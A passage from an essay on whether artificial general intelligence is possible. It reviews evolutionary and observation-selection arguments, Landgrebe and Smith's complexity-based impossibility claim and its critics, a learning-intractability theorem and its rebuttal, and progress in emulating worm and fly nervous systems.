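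Piccinini, however, was arguing against the theory that the brain works by computing, which need not be true for AGI to be possible. Forecasters simulate the weather on computers without assuming that clouds compute. He treats approximate simulation as a separate question, and Chalmers's argument requires only an approximation. Randomness is also a smaller problem here, because an emulation only has to behave as a person might, not predict what a particular person will do next.

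The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as still an open question whether a Turing machine can approximate every finite physical system. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation can start from a state that a computer can describe and evolve in a way no computer can approximate. Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Other physicists and mathematicians have described a computer that would use the way gravity slows time to solve a problem no Turing machine can solve.

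These cases are a reason not to treat the thesis as certain, but little reason to doubt that a computer can simulate a brain. Piccinini sees little reason to believe that neurons can use exotic resources such as the unusual spacetimes that some of these designs exploit. The thesis could be false of something near a black hole and still be true of brains, so we should be more confident that a computer could simulate a brain than that it could simulate every physical system.

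Even if the thesis is true, a simulation might be too slow to be useful. Computer scientists have a separate thesis that ordinary computers can simulate any other computing device without an enormous slowdown, but quantum computers may refute it. If human thought depended on large-scale quantum computation, a digital computer might be able to emulate a brain in principle but never finish in practice.

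### What a blind process managed to do

Chalmers also gave an evolutionary argument, which bears more directly on whether people can work out how to build AGI. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was making. People can plan, so they should be able to do the same much faster. Chalmers tightened the first premise to say that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who rejects the premise has to appeal to divine help, some other non-mechanical process or extraordinary luck. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976, comparing intelligence with flight, which birds had shown to be possible long before people flew.

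Natural selection produced brains without any understanding of how they work, so our own lack of understanding can't show that AGI is out of reach. But evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms to work with, so it matters how hard brains were to produce.

In one version of the argument, described in Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), engineers repeat evolution by simulating it on fast computers. To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom allowed for 10²⁵ neurons in all the animals alive at one time, most of them in insects. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second of simulated time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹, or 10³⁷, operations per second. With cruder or more detailed models of neurons, their estimates ranged from 10³¹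 to 10⁴⁴.

The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. Affordable computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate closing even the smallest gap, a factor of 10¹⁵, would take a century. Engineers could certainly be more efficient than natural selection, much of which goes toward traits like resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and they doubted that this version of the argument would succeed.

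According to the other version, evolution's success is a sign that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, so engineers will probably find one without having to repeat evolution. Both versions rely on the assumption that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

### Why everyone finds that intelligence evolved

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth isn't enough to support this assumption, as Shulman and Bostrom explained. Suppose intelligence evolves on only a tiny fraction of the planets that have life. The only beings who can ask how hard it was are those on planets where it evolved, so all of them will find that it did. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved easily. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed.

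Suppose the universe contains 10²⁰ planets with life, and someone gives each of two hypotheses a credence of 0.5. On Easy, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets. On Hard, it evolves on one in 10¹⁸. If this person picked one of the planets at random and then discovered intelligence there, the discovery would favour Easy by 10¹⁷ to 1. But we are asking about Earth because we evolved here, not because we picked it at random.

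Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom considered the two leading approaches. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also take their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

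They illustrated the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. Someone wakes up in one of the rooms and hasn't seen its number. On the self-sampling assumption, heads and tails are still equally likely, because everyone would wake up in a room either way. On the self-indication assumption, tails is a hundred times as likely, because a hundred times as many people are created if the coin lands tails. If the person then learns that their room is one of the first ten, the probability of heads rises to 100/101 on the self-sampling assumption, since only 1 per cent of the people created after tails would be in those rooms. On the self-indication assumption, heads and tails are now equally likely.

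The same reasoning applies to the planets, if each civilisation has about the same number of observers.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Planets where intelligence evolves | 10¹⁹ | 100 |
| Share of civilisations that find it evolved on their own planet | 100% | 100% |
| Starting credence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence on the self-sampling assumption | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence on the self-indication assumption | almost 1 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

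On the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved is not evidence for either hypothesis, provided the universe is large enough for somebody to evolve whichever is true. If the universe contained only a thousand planets with life, Hard would make it very unlikely that anyone existed, so our existence would count against Hard. On the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence for Easy.

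The self-indication assumption therefore rescues the evolutionary argument, but it has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made extremely hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution, someone who accepted the assumption could still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution. They would also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, provided they gave that idea any positive probability to begin with. These consequences are a reason to be wary of using the assumption to settle a question about biology.

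### Crows, octopuses and the age of the Earth

Under the self-sampling assumption, the history of life can still provide evidence. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened twice. If the same ability evolved separately in other animals, that suggests it isn't very hard to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving fairly clever animals from the first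 nervous systems was probably not extremely hard.

This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, so that step could have been arbitrarily unlikely. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible later. No other species has reached the human level, so the last step to that level could be the hard one, although humans may have taken over the planet before any rival could evolve. The brains of crows and octopuses may also work in a way that could never scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program plays chess well but can't be adapted to most other tasks.

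The timing of evolution is evidence on both sides. The Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence took well over 4 billion of them to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this counts against intelligence evolving easily, because if it typically evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves earlier in the Earth's history. There is no particular reason for the typical time to be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably much longer, in which case most planets like ours never produce intelligence.

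But the same timing limits how many unlikely steps evolution could have taken. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to a burglar who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error. Among the rare burglars who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, whether it would normally take ten hours or a million years, and the time left at the end is about as long. So a burglar who finished with twelve minutes to spare probably did not open hundreds of hard locks.

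About 1.1 billion of the Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years remain, so intelligence arrived after 80 per cent of the time had passed. If there were *n* hard steps and all of them happened within the habitable period, the chance that they were finished this early is roughly 0.8ⁿ. This is 0.21 for seven steps, the figure Hanson calculated, and about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. The model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, it limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step with odds of one in a billion billion would fit the evidence.

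Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolutionary argument survives, with strong support on the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support on the self-sampling assumption. How much this matters depends on how closely the difficulty for evolution tracks the difficulty for engineers. Suppose someone thinks people will find out how to build AGI with probability 0.9 if Easy is true and 0.5 if Hard is true. Based on the planet example alone, this person's overall credence is 0.7 on the self-sampling assumption and 0.9 on the self-indication assumption.

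The selection effect doesn't weaken the existence proof. Even on Hard, a hundred planets, including Earth, have intelligent life, and one is enough to show that intelligence is possible. The selection effect doesn't affect the argument for emulation either, because copying a brain doesn't require repeating the search that produced it. A thief who would need centuries to guess a combination can copy it from a piece of paper in seconds. Neuroscientists have brains to study, but they can't yet read enough of them to make a copy.

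## The argument that brains cannot be modelled, so AGI cannot be built

Most people who argue from ignorance of the brain say only that nobody understands it yet. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that nobody ever will, at least not well enough to build AGI. They argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and reply to its critics. In outline, it runs as follows:

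1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates, and AGI is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium and reacts differently in different contexts. Even the set of states it can be in changes over time. A mechanical clock may be complicated, but it isn't complex in this sense, because explicit equations capture what it does. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. They don't think faster computers would help, because engineers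 would still lack the model.

If neuroscientists eventually learn what engineers need to know, today's ignorance only delays AGI. But if they never can, and engineers have no other way to get that knowledge, engineers will never build AGI, even though brains show that matter can be intelligent.

### Why they think learning from data must fail

Engineers now train most AI programs on examples instead of writing them by hand. Landgrebe and Smith argue that training cannot supply the model of the brain that nobody can write down, and their argument relies on a property called ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate cases. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who each roll once.

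They borrow their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. It is a gamble in which a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds a few players' enormous winnings raise the expected wealth to about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only about one player in seven has made money.

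Engineers train a machine learning program by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a set of examples, and they expect it to make few errors on new cases. The standard theory supports this expectation only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, so new cases will keep coming from outside the distribution that engineers sampled. One of their examples is conversation, because each dialogue creates its own context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting. They conclude that no sample of human behaviour could be adequate.

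But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn about. Suppose a coin might be biased to any degree in either direction. Across many such coins, half of all tosses land heads, but a single coin lands heads at a rate that depends on its own bias, so the two averages differ. Anyone can still estimate a coin's bias by tossing it. A computer can also play Peters's gamble well. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and 0.9 after a loss. The typical player then gains about 0.6 per cent a round, and a program of a few lines could follow this rule.

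Landgrebe and Smith grant that the gamble is simple and deny that success with it would carry over to real complex systems. That is reasonable, but then non-ergodicity alone isn't enough to support their conclusion. They need the stronger claim that human life has too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn from. But it has many, including grammar, arithmetic, the behaviour of falling objects and most of what people say in shops. When new cases differ from the examples a program learned from, the theory no longer guarantees that the program will do well, but it doesn't follow that it will do badly, and people have no such guarantee either.

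### Simulating a brain in principle

The obvious objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it if the physical Church–Turing thesis is true. Landgrebe and Smith make three replies:

- The thesis is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and they think modern physics does not support it, because physicists' models mostly fit artificial or highly idealised settings.
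- The thesis says that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it wouldn't be able to predict an open environment.

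Landgrebe and Smith describe their position as a version of strict materialism and say they have never suggested that intelligence involves anything non-physical. They deny that anyone can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, but they don't claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew the equations. So they accept that a physical system can be intelligent, and their second reply doesn't rule out an intelligent digital computer in principle. Their conclusion is that people cannot discover how to build one, although the phrase "mathematically impossible" makes it sound like Lindemann's proof about squaring the circle.

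The first reply is fair, although someone can be confident that computers can simulate brains while doubting that they can simulate everything in nature. The second is the strongest, and it succeeds against any plan to simulate a particular person atom by atom. But Chalmers's argument for emulation needs only a coarser simulation. The people building it wouldn't have to measure anyone's exact state, because a simulated brain that started in a slightly different state would be like a slightly different person. They would still need to know which details to leave out, but that is a much smaller gap in knowledge.

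The requirement in the third reply is too strict, because the person whose brain the simulation copied couldn't predict an open environment either. If the simulation received the same sights and sounds as that person, it would respond as they would, and so would be intelligent by any behavioural standard.

Other critics of the argument cite the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorems don't guarantee that training on finite data would ever find that network, and that they apply only to a fixed function, whereas the situations people face keep changing. Landgrebe and Smith are right about training, because the theorems show only that a suitable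 network exists.

### Inability and impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He notes that "complex systems cannot be modelled" could mean either that no currently known mathematics can model them or that no mathematics ever could. The conclusion that AGI is impossible requires the second meaning, but he finds that the book supports only the first. For example, the book says that nobody can model the central nervous system "using any existing form of mathematics", which does not rule out modelling it with new mathematics.

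Landgrebe and Smith say in the book that by impossible they mean impossible for a priori mathematical reasons, and they give the halting problem as an example. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport points out that the book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. To rule out new mathematics, Landgrebe and Smith say that the advance would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, but their descendants invented it.

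The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which the conservation of energy rules out whatever its design. Landgrebe and Smith at least propose a general principle, unlike most people who argue from ignorance of the brain. But their principle rests mainly on the failure of existing methods, so AGI is closer to squaring the circle before it was proved impossible in 1882 than to perpetual motion. Rapaport adds that Stefan Thurner and colleagues, the complex systems specialists whom the book cites, wrote that "complex systems are algorithmic" and that people can understand them.

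If all of nature is complex and nobody can model complex systems adequately, the principle should also count against engineering in general. Yet engineers built steam engines without an exact theory of turbulence, and meteorologists make useful forecasts. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that partial models are good enough for those purposes but not for AGI. They would then have to explain why AGI needs a better model than a steam engine did.

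### How good a model AGI would need

According to Rapaport's reconstruction, Landgrebe and Smith answer with a further premise, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software. He thinks this premise is unsupported. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, and a machine might likewise do what people do without working as they do. He compares them to someone who argues that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

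Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of accuracy. The book says that inexact predictions are not enough for an AGI meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers have never met this standard. Rapaport would ask only whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Human ability covers a wide range, and an AGI would only have to fall somewhere within it.

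The book's reply is that even a good approximation of a complex system will drift away from the real system exponentially fast. This is true of many systems, but it matters only for predicting what a particular system will do. A simulation of next month's weather will put the storms in the wrong places, but they will still be realistic storms. Likewise, if someone made two exact copies of a brain and only one heard a door slam, the copies might soon be thinking about different things, but both would still be intelligent.

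Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a model of the brain must be complete because intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. They point out that even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain. But a fault in one chip can crash a computer, even though its programs may run well on a machine with a different design. If damaging a part impairs a system, that shows the part matters in that system, but a substitute for the system might still work without copying the part in detail.

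### Whether a trained system has to model the brain

Neuroscientists may never fully explain the brain. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that complexity may limit how far anyone can match behaviour to brain measurements, and so may make it impossible to reduce one to the other. This claim is more cautious than Landgrebe and Smith's, and it is about explaining brains, not building machines. It matters for AGI only if building AGI requires that explanation.

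A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself. The result is in some sense a model of chess, but not of a grandmaster's brain, and its makers needn't know anything about neurons. So even if every program implements a model, as Landgrebe and Smith claim in the first step of their argument, an intelligent program could model the tasks that the brain performs rather than the brain itself.

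Landgrebe and Smith could reply that, unlike the world, chess has fixed rules. A machine that did everything people do would face an open environment, which they think nobody can model adequately either. But then the claim is that the world is too complex for any program to cope with, and that claim would be just as strong or weak if neuroscientists understood the brain completely.

Brains do cope with the world, which is a problem for this claim. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they must accept that a physical object does this. Either the brain manages without an adequate mathematical model of its surroundings, in which case a machine might too, or it contains such a model, in which case adequate models are possible. Landgrebe and Smith can still say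 that the brain uses some physical process that no obtainable program could match, even approximately. That may be true, but the complexity of the surroundings is not evidence for it, since the brain faces the same surroundings.

"Without any preparation" is also an exaggeration. An adult who copes with an unfamiliar city has decades of experience with streets, shops and strangers, and a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Rapaport notes that people always act on incomplete models of the world, and he suggests that this incompleteness is useful, since nobody could act if they had to take everything into account. If partial models are good enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why they are not good enough for machines. The best candidate is that machines generalise less well from what they have learned. Landgrebe and Smith do predict that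 machines tested on constantly renewed material will fail at whatever was absent from their training. But this is an empirical prediction that may or may not be right, and it does not follow from mathematics.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely it is that building AGI requires modelling the brain. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has a credence of 0.8 that nobody will ever model the brain adequately, and a credence of 0.2 that AGI is out of reach if nobody does. Their credence that nobody will model the brain and that AGI will be out of reach as a result should then be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If they became certain that nobody would ever model the brain, this would rise only to 0.2. They might have other reasons to doubt AGI, but learning that the brain will never be modelled would add little to their doubt unless building AGI depends on modelling it.

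### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, reach a similar conclusion without appealing to ignorance of the brain. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that an algorithm with human-like behaviour exists. They claim to prove that finding one by learning from examples of human behaviour is *intractable*, which means that the time or data required grows out of all proportion as the situations become more complex. On this view AGI is possible in principle and infeasible in practice.

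"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a probability distribution, *D*, of situations paired with what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program below a certain size whose behaviour is human-like. The program only has to choose human-like responses slightly more often than random choice would, which is 1 per cent of the time if 10 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one isn't negligible.

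The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and is promised that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. They must say which. Van Rooij and colleagues show that this problem is intractable, using a hardness result that Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

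Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled examples as if they were situations and human responses.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
3. If the best program does clearly better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

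Since no efficient method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no efficient method can solve AI-by-Learning. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until someone tests it rigorously.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in the first step of this procedure, which is that *D* changes its meaning during the proof. It is the distribution of human behaviour in Dr. Ingenia's task, but it can be almost any distribution in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the labelled examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then it couldn't be used to solve that problem. The proof does show that no efficient method can learn every distribution, but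 computer scientists have known results of that kind since the 1980s.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Guerzhoy notes that people's chess moves follow the rules of chess and that the images people see have a characteristic structure. He also shows that the proof would establish something false. Every step of the mathematics stays the same if one replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, which machines have done well since 2012.

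They succeed because of their *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some patterns over others before they receive any data. The networks that first did well on ImageNet detect the same local features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. No learning method is best for every distribution of data, but a method with the right bias can do very well on a particular one. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good bias for AGI, and claims only that no one has proved that nobody will. A child's brain presumably has a suitable bias, since children learn to behave like human beings from limited experience.

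A defender of the theorem might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any others. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, because human working memory is small and people rely on pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down along the way, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible for an uninteresting reason. He claims only that the proof fails to show that machines can't learn human-like behaviour, and doesn't claim to have proved that they can. His objection was published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem.

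Dr. Ingenia also has only examples of human behaviour to learn from. Someone who copied the structure of a brain, or discovered how it works, would have evidence that those examples don't contain. So even a correct version of the theorem would apply only to learning from behaviour, and it would make neuroscience more important to building AGI.

### The assumption behind the theorem

Even for arbitrary distributions, the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. A method is called efficient if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class for which an efficient method can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, which means roughly that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem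 in NP. Calling it intractable therefore assumes that P and NP are different. Because Hirahara's proof and Dr. Ingenia's method both involve random choices, the theorem in fact needs the stronger assumption that even efficient methods that use randomness can't solve everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

Even if these assumptions are true, they don't support everything that van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. They write that attempts to reach human-level complexity would consume "an *astronomical* amount of resources". NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't imply that the number of steps grows exponentially. Suppose a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. At *n* = 400, this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If it takes 2^√*n* steps instead, which is still not efficient in the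 technical sense, the same problem takes about a million steps, which a laptop could finish in under a second. NP-hardness also describes how the number of steps grows in the worst case as problems get larger without limit. Human behaviour is a single case of limited size, and the theorem doesn't show how many steps it would take to model.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, questions whether sceptics may assume that P and NP differ. He argues that physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language, so if producing such organisms is intractable, a physicalist must conclude either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened here, perhaps hidden by an observation selection effect. He thinks it is clearly easier to doubt that P and NP differ. But on the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't count against such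 an event if the universe is large enough. His argument also doesn't apply directly to Dr. Ingenia's task, since evolution didn't produce human beings by studying examples of human behaviour.

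## Which unknown facts about the brain could matter

Landgrebe and Smith claim to know that nobody will build AGI. A more moderate sceptic claims only that the brain may contain something undiscovered, that intelligence may depend on it, and that engineers may find it hard or impossible to reproduce. This claim is difficult to refute, because nobody can list what neuroscientists have yet to discover. But we can still ask how different discoveries would change our confidence that strong AI is possible.

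Some of the unknown facts are details, such as how strongly one neuron affects another. If intelligence depends on many of these details, copying a brain will be harder. Other unknown facts concern the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it learns, plans and recognises things. Engineers who don't know these procedures can't program them into a machine, though they might still copy a brain or find other procedures that work. A discovery in physics could be more serious, because if neurons rely on a process that no program can imitate, a digital computer might never be intelligent, however much time and money engineers had.

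### How much detail a copy needs

The first wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system was of the worm *C. elegans*. John White and colleagues published it in 1986, after 15 years of work. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to another.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to turn this diagram into a working simulation of the worm. OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass from its nervous system to its body and not back. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, added this feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail and zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. It doesn't yet reproduce the worm's other behaviour, such as sleeping and learning which smells go with food.

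Progress has been slow partly because the diagram leaves out a lot. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how other neurons responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often didn't travel as expected from the diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, which can carry such signals, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that no simulation accounted for them.

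The worm therefore supports part of the sceptic's case, because its wiring was not all that mattered. But the other factor was ordinary chemistry, which a computer can simulate once somebody has measured it. Few people have tried to emulate brains, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world are working directly on it. A copy may not have to be exact, because 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

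The argument that people who can't emulate 302 neurons can't hope to emulate billions also assumes that bigger nervous systems are harder in every way. Work on fruit flies casts doubt on this. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons built from a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain. Every neuron in the model is the same simple unit, which keeps a running total of its inputs that decays over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength of an individual synapse.

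When researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a model of the fly brain, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the model's connection strengths, that neuron fired in only 1 run out of 100. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron. Of the 11 types predicted to make a fly extend its mouthparts, 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one.

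The researchers describe this as more than 90 per cent accuracy, which is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting no effect would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. But someone who picked 11 types at random would expect to find only one or two of the 14 that had the effect. One of the model's mistakes concerned a type of neuron that probably works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

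Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a similar, untrained model of 172,433 neurons into a simulated body. (A connectome is a complete wiring diagram.) In arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the researchers rewired the network so that each neuron had the same number of connections but connected to different neurons, the fly reached 18 per cent. A random walk reached about 7 per cent.

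The researchers supplied some of the control themselves. They wrote the rule that turned neural activity into steps, and that rule took part of its steering signal directly from neurons in the brain. In the model, only seven of 15 pathways with known functions passed the tests that the researchers had set in advance. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump couldn't pass its signal on until the researchers added a gap junction by hand. Any odour set off 68 per cent of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly, until they turned one class of synapse down to 15 per cent of its strength.

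These results are easy to overstate. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord appeared in 2026, with more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. People were soon posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that one of these flies had overlearned a single music track and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, software trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties.

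Larger brains are much further from a complete map. Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | All, in several worms | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 170,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
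| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients |

The mouse map, published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers had recorded the activity of many of these neurons while the mouse was alive, which makes the data unusually useful for learning how structure relates to function.

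Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would lower the cost for a human brain to $86 billion.

Recording a living brain's activity is harder than scanning a dead brain, because microscopes can spend years on a dead one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only part of any mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. Anyone copying a human brain would therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody can yet do this reliably. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, however, the key findings of the *State of Brain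 Emulation Report 2025* describe faithful emulation as increasingly plausible, perhaps within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less.

### One neuron or a thousand

Mammals' neurons may also be more complicated than the simple units in the fly models. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) measured this by training an artificial network to imitate one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The network needed between five and eight layers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, gives the requirement as 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons. Multiplying this by the number of neurons in a human brain would imply that emulation needs hundreds of times as much computing power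 as a count of neurons suggests.

But the result depends heavily on the type of network. Beniaguev and colleagues' network had about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit with slowly fading memories, as real neurons have, that matched the same neuron with about 53,000 parameters. A version that first added up neighbouring inputs, as a branch of a neuron does, needed only about 8,000, or about six for each of the neuron's 1,278 inputs. Most of the first network's complexity therefore came from using a type of network poorly suited to imitating a neuron.

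*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are harder for such networks to imitate than rat neurons, so imitating human neurons may take more parameters. ELSC adds that nobody knows how much of a neuron's computing ability the brain uses. All these networks imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron rather than a living cell, so the results can't reveal biology that the model left out, and they aren't evidence that neurons do anything a computer can't.

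### Why most of the detail may not matter

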